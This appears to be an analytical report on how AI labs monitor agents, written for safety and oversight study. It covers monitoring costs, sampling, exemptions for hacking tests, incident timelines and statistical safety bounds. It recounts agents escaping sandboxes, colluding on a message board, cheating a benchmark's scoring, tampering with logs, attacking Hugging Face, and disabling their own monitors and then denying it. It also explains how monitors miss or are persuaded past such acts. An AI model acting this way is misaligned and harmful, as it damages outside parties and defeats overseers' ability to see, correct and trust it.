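The 20% applies only to monitored inference. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute goes to monitored inference. If monitored agents used 30% of the total, monitoring would add 6% to it, and if they used 5%, it would add 1%. A spokesperson said that the cost reflects internal research and that OpenAI will not pass it on to customers.

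In a chain of monitors, the cost depends on how much activity each stage passes to the next. As a share of the agents' own compute, it is:

cost = c₀ + p₁c₁ + p₁p₂c₂ + …

Each c is a stage's cost relative to that of the activity it reviews, p₁ is the share of all activity that the first stage passes on, and p₂ is the share of that activity that the second stage passes on. Suppose activation probes cost 0.1% as much as the agent they watch, a reviewer model 50%, and an investigating agent 500%. If the probes pass on 15% of activity and the reviewer passes on 1% of what it reads, the total is 0.1% + 7.5% + 0.75%, or about 8%. A reviewer that read everything would cost 50% before any investigation. These numbers are invented, but they show why a lab would put a cheap screen first even though it may miss things.

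OpenAI says the cost varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads. It may also have changed since August, when the probes were the first stage of the whole system. By October, frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic went straight to the reviewer, which probably made them more expensive to monitor.

A lab can also save money by concentrating its monitoring on its strongest models. In August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capability, and then extended the requirement to everything Astra did with tools. Diario TI reports that by October OpenAI monitored every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra. It monitored most workloads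 for other models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal Codex traffic whatever the model.

This ranking amounts to an argument from inability: a weaker model can do less harm, so the lab can monitor it less. That is reasonable but incomplete, because the risk also depends on how an agent is run. When OpenAI studied the July attack, it found that agents could become more likely to take part as their tasks got harder and as they did more reasoning. A model just below the threshold, with a very large reasoning budget and an impossible task, might be riskier than a stronger model on a routine job.

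### Sampling and the supply of human reviewers

A lab that could afford the compute to monitor everything might still not have enough people to review the alerts. Suppose a monitor that samples 0.2% of a workload sends ten cases a week to human reviewers. With the same settings, monitoring the whole workload would send them about 5,000. At 15 minutes each, those cases would take 1,250 hours a week, or about 31 people working full time. The lab could add more automated filters or make the monitor less sensitive, but either change would remove some real cases along with the false alarms.

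Most alerts are also less serious than they first appear. Google DeepMind built a prototype that reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks after the fact. According to Diario TI's comparison of three labs (2026), the company found that most flagged events came from misunderstandings or excessive zeal, with no hostile intent. Somebody still has to review these cases, since an overzealous agent can do real damage, but a reviewer who sees hundreds of them may become less careful.

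OpenAI gives false alarms as its reason for not paging staff around the clock about every workload. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in October, it found that the company's human review ran days behind. A much higher sampling rate would have increased the backlog unless Anthropic had also hired more reviewers or improved its filters.

A random sample will probably miss a single disastrous act, so a lab that lightly samples a dangerous workload is relying on another safeguard to prevent the disaster. In hacking tests, the sandbox was that safeguard.

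### Why hacking tests ran with fewer safeguards

The tests at the centre of the July attack came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, the company ran them without its usual protections because it needed to know the model's full ability before deciding what safeguards a release would require. In its products, classifiers block dangerous hacking requests. If they had been on during the tests, a low score could have meant either that the model lacked the skill or that a classifier had stopped it.

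Besides removing the classifiers, OpenAI ran the agents without the standing instructions that tell its commercial agents to stay within bounds. It also ran them without auto-review, in which a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions before the agent's software carries them out. Some agents could do far more reasoning than any customer's agent, because OpenAI wanted to find the upper limit of their ability.

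These choices changed how the agents behaved as well as what they could do. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI gave models the instructions and software that Codex uses in production. This could reduce their tendency to compromise systems outside the task to less than 1% of what it had been under the lighter setup, which was used in a test designed to reveal maximum ability.

OpenAI accepted this because the agents had no intended route to the public internet. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the safeguards were off because the company meant the models to stay inside the sandbox. Anthropic also relied on sandboxes in its training and evaluations. If an agent can't reach anything that matters, it can't do much harm, so reading its transcript seems to bring little benefit for the expense.

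A filter that blocks the agent can make test scores inaccurate, which is a good reason to switch it off during tests. Offline monitoring doesn't affect the scores, so the case for exempting tests from it depended on cost and on confidence in the sandbox.

Hacking tests pose a particular problem for monitoring because hacking is the assigned task. OpenAI says its production classifiers would have flagged the agents' outputs in ExploitGym as unsafe, and offers this as evidence that its normal safeguards would have detected the attack. But a classifier that flags any hacking would also have flagged agents that stayed inside the sandbox and followed their instructions. The results for auto-review are more useful because it assesses particular actions. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tested. A monitor for hacking tests has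 to distinguish an attack on the practice target from an attack on anything else, so it needs information about the test's boundaries.

### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had two kinds of monitoring that could have caught the July attack. Its security tools, which covered the research network and the computers on it, were on and gave staff several warnings of odd activity on the network. Its misbehaviour monitors, which read agents' transcripts, were off for internal hacking tests, so no automated system was reading the agents' own explanations of what they were doing.

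The problems began in training, two months before the attack. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it on a service that many agents shared. Other agents found the note and left their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way onto the internet, which was forbidden. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time, but the agents kept using the board. The table lists the later times when somebody noticed a problem.

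| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious scanning of the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| Sunday 5 July | The shared service had failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
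| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| Sunday 19 July | A security tool reported unusual account activity | OpenAI investigated, stopped the tests and on 20 July connected its agents to the break-in |

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator control across several groups of machines. OpenAI made the connection a week after the break-in ended, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to its own incident.

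An outside investigation by METR (2026) and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly. People had previously assumed one or two were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators depended on OpenAI for their evidence, and the company gave them a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August, after they noted that their material was incomplete.

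A monitor would have had plenty to find in these agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across all of ExploitGym. They then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI found that the models discussed such deception very openly in their chains of thought. The tampering attempts it observed did not affect the logs that its monitors would have read.

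The alert of 27 June did not stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the on-call decision but not the reasoning behind it. Responders may have taken the scanning for a side effect of a hacking exercise. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue. It also concedes in its technical report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July. Responders could learn from a network alert that agents were scanning machines. If they had read the transcripts, they could also have learned that agents were cooperating to cheat, and they might have made a different decision.

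OpenAI's accounts of what it monitored before July do not quite match. On 18 August, the company said it had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs. In its technical report of 26 August, it said the earlier monitoring had focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads". This matters because the message board began during training runs. If monitors covered those runs, they either missed weeks of improvised messages or raised flags that led to nothing. If the runs were not monitored, the deliberate gap was wider than the 18 August post implied. Both statements could be true if OpenAI did not count these training runs as frontier runs, but it has not said so.

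Reviewing even a random sample of training transcripts might have revealed the problem early. OpenAI later reviewed millions of transcripts and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks over a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The rate of more serious unauthorised communication between agents had also risen sharply. If staff had seen such a trend in June, they would have had a strong reason to doubt that a sandbox alone was enough for hacking tests in July.

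### The replay and the September incident

In OpenAI's replay of the attack, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This suggests that exempting hacking tests from monitoring was a serious mistake, since a working monitor would have given staff more than a day to act.

The result is weaker than it looks, however, because OpenAI ran the test itself and, as Diario TI notes, nobody has published an independent check. By then the company had also spent weeks improving its ability to recognise this kind of behaviour in old transcripts. If those improvements also went into the monitors, the replay tested them on much the same cases that had been used to improve them.

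It is also unclear which event OpenAI counted from. According to the technical report's timeline, agents reached the public internet early on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first extracted internal data from Hugging Face. An alert half an hour after that contact would have come roughly three days before the break-in. The figure of "more than 30 hours" fits better with the night of 9 July, when agents broke out of a test machine and one of them then reached the internet. If OpenAI counted from that night, the published figures don't show whether the monitors would have caught the earlier contact.

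Even a prompt alert is useful only if someone is there to act on it. In August, OpenAI described round-the-clock pages for its most severe alerts without limiting them to one workload, but by October only frontier training had them. An alert from a test on the night of Thursday 9 July could have waited until the next morning and still left staff most of Friday to respond. If the agents had escaped a day later, an alert that didn't automatically pause the work might have waited until Monday 13 July, when they had already been inside Hugging Face for two days. Such a delay is plausible because all three of the security alerts in June and July came at a weekend.

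The training-run incident of 20 September is better evidence, because nobody had prepared the monitors for that particular case. The model got onto the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. It was a Sunday, but frontier training is the workload whose alerts page staff around the clock. Business Today reports that the team was able to investigate while the run was still under way. In the July attack, OpenAI took more than a week to respond after the first break-in at Hugging Face.

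The September model got out of its sandbox even though OpenAI had spent much of the summer strengthening it. A lab that had treated the stronger sandbox as a reason to stop monitoring would have repeated the mistake of July. The monitors shortened the time the model had on the internet before someone could step in, but they did not keep it from getting there. One success doesn't establish a detection rate, because OpenAI's account would not include incidents that the monitors missed.

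### Anthropic's cyber tests

Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause: a misconfiguration left hacking tests connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four incidents (three disclosed on 30 July and one found in August) happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

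Two secondary accounts of Anthropic's August risk report, by rud.is and Diario TI, say that these incidents happened in traffic that Anthropic sampled at only 0.2%. Anthropic's announcement of 31 August is consistent with this but says only that automated reviews generally covered a sample of evaluation transcripts, so the figure is probable but not certain. The figure also describes Anthropic's review after the fact, so it doesn't show whether the outside partner was watching its own tests.

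At a rate of 0.2%, the sample had little chance of including any of the four incidents. If each incident had filled one transcript, the chance of reviewing at least one would have been about 0.8%. If together they had filled 50 transcripts, the chance would still have been below 10%. Anthropic found the first three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts from cyber tests in which Claude might have had internet access. A random 0.2% sample of those transcripts would have contained about 280.

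The later search of 481 million transcripts shows how a lab can reduce the cost of a wide review. A first scan for signs of internet access left only 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. A lab that keeps its records can therefore go back over activity it chose not to monitor. But the fourth incident happened in January, so a review in August was far too late to limit any damage.

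Full monitoring might not have caught these incidents either. Diario TI reports that, in an incident involving Mythos 5, another Claude model, METR found that the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it could not see the model's chain of thought, but only about 1% when it could. These figures suggest that the model's justifications persuaded the monitor as well. Anthropic names motivated reasoning as one of two alignment problems behind the summer's incidents. In the misconfigured tests, a monitor that read the instructions would have read that the internet was unreachable, and might have accepted an attack on a real company as part of the simulation. A check of the network connection would not have had that weakness.

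On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own hacking tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and had again switched off the cyber safeguards. No sandbox separated the agent from the outside world, so the argument from the sandbox did not apply and monitoring was one of the few protections left. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which restores the sandbox but may make some tests less realistic.

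### When an exemption should end

Labs can't review everything with equal care, and some exemptions are sensible. A weak model without tools needs little monitoring, and few people would want a lab to use a fifth of its inference compute to watch one. Exempting a model because its sandbox is strong is riskier. A monitor adds little while the sandbox holds, but if the sandbox fails, the monitor may be the only thing that can raise the alarm.

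Exempting hacking tests was particularly risky, because they measure how well a model gets through security controls. The better a model scores, the less reason we have to believe that a sandbox will hold it. Impossible tasks made the problem worse, because an agent that can't succeed by legitimate means has more reason to look for a way out. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

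A lab could still exempt a workload from monitoring at first, as long as the exemption ends when the assumption behind it proves false. Network alarms cost far less than reading every transcript, and an alarm could automatically switch on full monitoring for the workload that triggered it. OpenAI had the information it needed to switch on full monitoring. By late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, some of its staff knew that agents were reaching the internet, and by 27 June responders knew that agents in a hacking test had a message board.

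The losses from the attack also make the savings look small. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept many other workloads offline for longer while it moved them to safer environments. If monitoring adds 20% to a workload's compute, the compute the workload uses in two weeks would be enough to monitor it for ten. This comparison is crude. It may overstate the loss, because OpenAI may have used the idle machines for something else, but it also leaves out the harm to Hugging Face and the weeks OpenAI's staff spent investigating.

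## Unintended gaps: misclassified traffic, wrong settings and workloads started by agents

When a lab deliberately leaves its hacking tests unmonitored, somebody knows about the gap and can disclose or close it. Other gaps are accidental, and the lab may keep counting the unmonitored activity as monitored or not count it at all.

These gaps usually arise because labs attach monitoring to something around the model, such as a coding tool, a platform or a setting in a job's configuration. People and agents can also call the model from a private script, through an older API or on a platform built for another purpose. None of that activity reaches a monitor until somebody connects its source to one.

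### Agents that look like something else

OpenAI's August rule requires monitoring when advanced models use tools. To apply a rule like this, a lab needs software that can recognise an agent's requests. The lab's own coding tool is easy to recognise because it labels its sessions in a known way. But an employee's home-made setup may not mark its tool calls in the standard format, so its traffic can look like ordinary conversation.

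A classification mistake can remove nearly all review. At Anthropic's August rates, if the system recognised neither the scaffold nor the tool use, a potentially serious tool call's chance of review by the fuller monitor would fall from 25% to 0.02%.

The mistake also distorts the coverage figure. Suppose one million transcripts are labeled "agent" and ten million are labeled "chat", but 1% of those labeled "chat" are really from agents. If the monitor reads everything labeled "agent", the lab will report that it covers 100% of its agent traffic. The true figure is about 91%, because 100,000 agent transcripts were neither monitored nor counted. The lab can't discover this from its monitoring records. It could have a model read a random sample of the transcripts labeled "chat". This would be fairly cheap, since a few thousand transcripts are enough to reveal an error rate of 1%.

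Subagents create more opportunities for error. If a lab has to switch monitoring on separately for each agent, and this fails 1% of the time, a job with one parent and five subagents has about a 6% chance of containing at least one unmonitored agent. Having each subagent inherit its parent's monitor works only if the parent has one. In the Anthropic incident where a subagent deleted jobs on a computing cluster, the parent had no monitor either.

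Outside testers have found ways for agents' work to escape monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but CNA reports that METR has not evaluated that claim.

### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic's August risk report describes a wrong setting that, from May 2025 to April 2026, kept misuse classifiers from running on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude models. These classifiers block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon, and do not monitor agents' conduct.

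The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated the 133 million unfiltered exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with a model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic concedes that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for. Anthropic thinks someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

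The cause was a single flag in Anthropic's software that Anthropic intended only for internal use but that was active on the contractors' traffic. The flag switched off both blocking and logging, so the exchanges never entered the records that Anthropic's review systems use. Staff who checked those records would have found none of the contractors' requests, dangerous or otherwise. The exchanges remained only in the raw transcripts, and someone would have needed a reason to go back to them.

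The Next Web does not report how Anthropic found the gap, but it describes an outside tip in April 2026 about a separate failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without the blocking classifiers for biology. The access had been open for several weeks before the tip alerted Anthropic, which then contained it within 90 minutes.

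Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

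This is fairly reassuring, though it depends on Sonnet 5 having recognised the dangerous requests. The red-teaming transcripts are less reassuring, because red-teaming was the job Anthropic thought an attacker might have obtained, and a real attempt would look much like an assigned one. If five of the 378 transcripts had come from an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have had only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them.

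Anthropic wrote that the discovery of this gap pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also raised the risk level it had published in February from very low to low, because it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in the February report.

The company has other reasons for this caution. It had Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report, and one of the model's criticisms was that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. The misconfigured hacking tests also went unnoticed until Anthropic searched its old transcripts. thezvi points out that events at OpenAI prompted that search, and therefore doubts that Anthropic's routine monitoring would detect serious misbehaviour.

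A misuse filter and an agent monitor look for different things, but both can check only the traffic that other software sends them. The biology classifiers could have shown an excellent detection rate in every test during the eleven months while protecting none of the contractors' chats. The same fault in an agent monitor could do more damage, because a late review can't undo an agent's deletions or attacks.

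### Monitoring that agents leave out or remove

Engineers increasingly ask agents to build and launch other jobs, such as an evaluation or a new service that runs a model. The agent then writes the job's configuration, including the setting that turns monitoring on or off. A lab can therefore monitor every agent its employees start and still have unmonitored agents in the jobs those agents launch.

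In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened or removed misbehaviour monitoring during ordinary engineering work, and that one had denied it when the user asked. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates the cases to 3 and 6 October and identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring off. The agent itself remained monitored in those cases, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

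The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models only on 1 October, after an 11-day pause to strengthen its containment. Better containment does little to stop an agent from changing a monitor's settings when the agent has permission to edit the code that contains them.

OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, P0, the only one that pages its security team immediately. Neither run stopped automatically. The lower rating has some justification. The agents were not attacking anything, and *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed no outside parties as affected. But the harm from a missing monitor depends on what happens afterwards, which may be unknown because the monitor is missing. It would make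 more sense to rate such a case by the most serious thing the monitor was meant to catch.

US government agencies have proposed a definition that comes closer to this. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of very advanced AI. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise measures meant to ensure human oversight. The definition doesn't require an outside victim. OpenAI's two cases would probably qualify, depending on how one reads "significant".

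### What OpenAI doesn't know about the cause

OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for what the agents did, but it is considering two possibilities. The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, and so treated the monitor like any other software that was in the way of the task. Or they may have a tendency to evade this kind of monitoring in particular.

The two explanations call for different remedies. An agent that doesn't understand the monitor's purpose should also be careless with backups, tests and other protections, and clearer instructions should help with all of them. An agent that tends to evade monitoring would remove monitors more often than it removes comparable software, and clearer instructions might teach it only which removals people notice.

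OpenAI plans to build paired evaluations, presumably two versions of a task that differ only in whether they involve a monitor or an ordinary component. If agents removed both equally often, that would favour the first explanation. The company also wants to restart agents many times from the same point in a recorded session. One removal in 1,000 attempts would suggest a rare slip, while 400 would suggest that the situation tends to produce the behaviour. Researchers will also examine the models' activations, since an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

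Overzealousness may explain why an agent would remove a monitor, but it is a weaker explanation for why the agent would then deny doing so. Still, models also give false accounts of work unrelated to monitoring, so the denial doesn't establish that the agent wanted to escape oversight. Two cases are too few to settle the question, and OpenAI is right to run tests before choosing an explanation.

### Enforcing the rules where the model runs

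OpenAI's first remedy was to give Auto-Review, which checks some tool calls before they run, specific instructions to detect and block attempts to disable misbehaviour monitoring. This was quick and probably easy, because OpenAI already required Auto-Review for all internal Codex use. But it isn't a strong guarantee, because OpenAI had already expected Auto-Review to block attempts to get round security measures, and agents that employees run outside Codex may not have it at all.

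A more robust approach is to enforce monitoring at the point where the model is served, meaning the inference engine that runs the model and produces its output. Every agent needs the engine for its next step, whatever tool or script it runs in. OpenAI's Control Room, which the company announced on 9 November, works at this point. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes the procedure:

1. When a job starts, its code requests a unique identifier from Control Room. Research jobs that use agents must also have an approved safety case.
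2. The job sends this identifier to the engine with every request for output.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitor or a person has ordered the job to stop, the engine refuses all its further requests.

OpenAI chose the engine because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often, while all research inference passes through a small number of centrally managed routes. A mistake in one job's code therefore shouldn't defeat the control, and neither should an agent's edits to a job's settings, as long as the agent can't also edit the engine.

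Control Room does not by itself put a monitor on every job. As Raj describes it, the engine checks whether a job has permission to run, not whether a monitor is reading its output, so a job with a valid identifier could run with a broken monitor. To make monitoring the default, the engine would have to send the monitor a copy of everything unless an authorized person had approved an exemption. Then, if someone forgot a setting, the monitor would stay on.

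That default would mainly require more compute. OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% extra compute was for workloads it had decided to monitor, and a universal default would add many low-risk ones. OpenAI has gone furthest towards this default for frontier reinforcement learning, where it says every job has a monitor. In August, Anthropic was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These controls address the same problem, but Anthropic has not said whether they work in the engine or in the tools around it.

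### Inventories and missing logs

An inventory lists every workload that uses a model and the monitor that covers it. It might have helped Anthropic in February, because listing the company's contractor platforms would very likely have led someone to ask what protected them. Control Room creates such a list automatically for OpenAI's research jobs, because a job without an identifier gets no output. A job that an agent launches should also appear on that list, even if the agent left out the monitor.

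A list can still omit whatever bypasses the system that compiles it. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that OpenAI therefore runs continuous sweeps, using both agents and ordinary programs, for engines that someone has started without Control Room or with the connection disabled. The sweeps take some compute, but the larger burden is probably the staff time needed to investigate what they find and keep the list accurate. The list covers only research infrastructure. OpenAI considers its customer-facing systems centralised enough to take down deployments by other means.

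Alarms for missing logs would take fewer resources. The lab would compare the number of requests its engines served with the number that reached the monitoring records, and alert someone if they differed by more than a small margin. At Anthropic's contractor platforms, the shortfall would have averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day. The count of served requests must come from a separate source, such as the engine's own meter, because a faulty flag might otherwise remove the same traffic from both totals.

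These alarms also take up staff attention. Logs often arrive late, so a strict margin would produce false alarms, and staff might silence them by adding the affected traffic to a list of known exceptions. The contractors' traffic carried a flag intended for legitimate internal use and could easily have ended up on such a list. To guard against this, a lab could test every route daily, including exempt ones, with a harmless request that should trigger the filter. Neither Raj nor Diario TI describes an alarm for missing logs in OpenAI's system, and Anthropic's August announcement of new safeguards did not include one.

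### Stopping unmonitored work automatically

OpenAI plans to automatically terminate any category of workload that fails to meet its monitoring requirements. This is the strictest remedy, because work without a monitor stops instead of running unseen. It also gives researchers a strong reason to fix monitoring problems quickly.

The more gaps remain when a lab starts ending ineligible activity, the more work it disrupts. If OpenAI had ended all ineligible activity in July, it would have stopped 0.8% of Codex traffic and, by METR's estimates, up to a quarter of the stronger models' traffic through the Responses API. Much of that work was presumably legitimate. A lab would do better to warn the owners of unmonitored jobs first and start ending those jobs once few remain.

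Control Room lets OpenAI carry out these stops. A job stops receiving model output within 35 seconds of an order. The delay occurs because engines briefly store their permissions instead of checking them each time, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. An agent that made a tool call every five seconds could make about seven more in 35 seconds. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the job's own program may keep running without the model, so a script that the agent had already started might continue.

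Deciding whether to stop a run can take much longer. In the September incident, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot, the alert and human review came quickly, but Diario TI reports that the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. The incident is therefore a weaker success for monitoring than the quick alert suggests. Control Room would have shortened only the final step of ending the run, unless the monitor had triggered the stop itself.

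Control Room also refuses all requests if it breaks down or someone disables it. By 9 November this applied to all research with frontier models, and OpenAI expected to extend it to the rest of its research within days. A fault in this one service can therefore halt the company's research, and staff under deadline pressure may want a way round it. But allowing requests through during a failure would be worse for safety, because an agent or an attacker could remove the control by making it crash.

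OpenAI has published no figures on how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms, and nobody outside the company has tested it. The evidence for its value is therefore OpenAI's own account of a system that was only weeks old in November.

Network controls provide some protection that doesn't depend on recognising the workload. OpenAI has cut its frontier training clusters off from the live internet and has its strongest models continually try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses. The US agencies recommend routing any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway. These measures apply to an unlabelled script or an agent's subagent as much as to a registered job. They may slow work that needs outside data, and they can't detect an agent that stays inside the network and plants a flaw in the company's own code.

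## The argument from monitoring to safety, premise by premise

A lab that cites monitoring as a reason to trust its agents is making an argument, though it rarely writes out every step. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. The monitor sees the activity that could cause the harm.
2. It recognises that harm.
3. Someone can act in time.
4. Activity that the monitor doesn't see is no more dangerous than activity it does see, or other safeguards make it safe.
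5. All this stays true as models and workloads change.

The lab concludes that the risk is acceptably low. The premises about seeing, recognising and acting match the factors in the chain formula for stopping a harmful act, and the lab can at least test them on activity it has recorded. Premise 4 is harder to support because it concerns activity that the lab may have no record of.

### Seeing the activity that matters

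A lab can monitor nearly all of its coding and still miss the activity that would cause a particular harm. Suppose the harm is an agent copying a model's weights out of the company. If the weights sit on a research cluster and the monitor reads only employees' coding sessions, covering 99.9% of those sessions does almost nothing to detect the copying. Charnock and colleagues make the general point that high coverage in one category can leave important gaps elsewhere.

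The lab's best reply is to start from the harm instead of the traffic, by listing the ways an agent could get at the weights and naming the monitor that covers each one. OpenAI plans something similar. According to Help Net Security, it will require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload, explaining in writing why the monitoring of that category is good enough.

This would be an improvement, but separate safety cases can miss harm that crosses categories. During a coding session, an agent might plant a flaw that does damage only when a training run uses the code. Someone reviewing only one of those workloads might see nothing wrong. Charnock and colleagues also want assessors to check how a lab with monitors of different strengths assigns traffic to them, so that agents with access to safety-critical systems don't get the weaker monitors.

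### Recognising the harm

A monitor's detection rate depends on what it can read. *Truthgate* (2026), a paper on checking the work of coding agents, cites an experiment on two kinds of reward hacking. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught 95% of cases, while one that read only actions and outputs caught 60%.

A fall in the detection rate from 95% to 60% would weaken the argument but not defeat it, since a monitor that catches 60% of the instances of a recurring problem will soon reveal it. The argument fails when the detection rate for some kind of harm is close to zero, because then even a long clean record is almost no evidence about that harm. Deliberate concealment could lower the rate that far. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes many instances during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol in which the model left instructions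 for its future iterations on how to hide mistakes or unusual behaviour from testers. OpenAI evidently found these instances, but it can't know how many others it missed.

A lab can reply that serious harm usually takes several steps, and the monitor needs to flag only one. If a plan has ten visible steps and the monitor has a 20% chance of flagging each, it has about an 89% chance of flagging at least one. But this assumes that the misses are independent. If the agent's excuse keeps the monitor from flagging the first step, the same excuse will probably keep it from flagging the other nine.

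Labs can also look for kinds of misbehaviour that their monitors might not detect. OpenAI's auditor agents, which search for situations that make a model misbehave, have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost data. The company plans to make this auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases. Auditing is a good response to the worry that monitors detect only the kinds of failure seen before, although an auditor built from similar models might miss the same failures as the monitors.

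### Acting in time

Whether someone can act in time depends on how quickly the harm happens. OpenAI took two and a half hours to end its September training run. A response that fast might have interrupted the Hugging Face attack, which unfolded over many hours, but it would be too late to stop an agent that deletes a database in seconds.

Written rules are weak evidence that staff will respond quickly. The September run continued well past the 30-minute limit in OpenAI's August rules. The Tribune reports that, based on its replay of the July attack, OpenAI believes the warning would have let responders interrupt the agents well before they could reach outside services. That assumes the responders would have acted quickly and been willing to stop a hacking test. The on-call staff had declined to stop one in June.

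A lab can answer the objection by making a different claim for each kind of harm. For slow harm, it can rely on offline monitoring and publish the longest delays it has seen in practice as well as the typical ones. For fast, irreversible harm, it must either use blocking monitoring or deny the agent the permissions needed to cause the harm.

### A bound on what the monitor doesn't see

Suppose a monitor has reviewed n transcripts, drawn independently at random, and has found no serious incidents. Let p be the true rate of serious incidents and d the detection rate. The probability that a given transcript contains an incident and the monitor flags it is pd. The probability that the monitor flags nothing in n transcripts is therefore (1 − pd)^n, or roughly e^(−npd).

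The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring. That happens when npd is about 3, which gives:

upper bound on p ≈ 3/(nd)

With 10 million transcripts and a detection rate of 0.5, the bound is 6 in 10 million. This depends heavily on the transcripts being independent. If they came from only 10,000 runs, and the agents within each run all behaved alike, the lab would have only 10,000 independent observations, and the bound would be 6 in 10,000 runs.

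Now suppose that 0.1% of all activity is unmonitored and the lab knows nothing else about it. The clean record doesn't rule out a serious incident in every unmonitored transcript. In the worst case, the overall rate is about 1 in 1,000, which is about 1,700 times the bound for monitored activity.

This is a logical bound, not an estimate. Nobody seriously expects every unmonitored transcript to contain a disaster. The bound is useful because it separates what the lab has learned from monitoring from what it is assuming about everything else. If u is the unmonitored share and q is the highest rate of serious incidents that could plausibly occur in it, then:

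overall bound = (1 − u) × 3/(nd) + u × q

Monitoring more of the same traffic reduces only the first term. If the lab reviewed 100 million transcripts instead of 10 million, the worst case would still be about 1 in 1,000. How large q could be matters more, so the table varies q and keeps u at 0.1%.

| Highest plausible rate in the unmonitored 0.1% | Overall bound, per 10 million transcripts |
|---|---|
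| Same as the bound for monitored activity | 6 |
| 100 times as high | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times as high | 12 |
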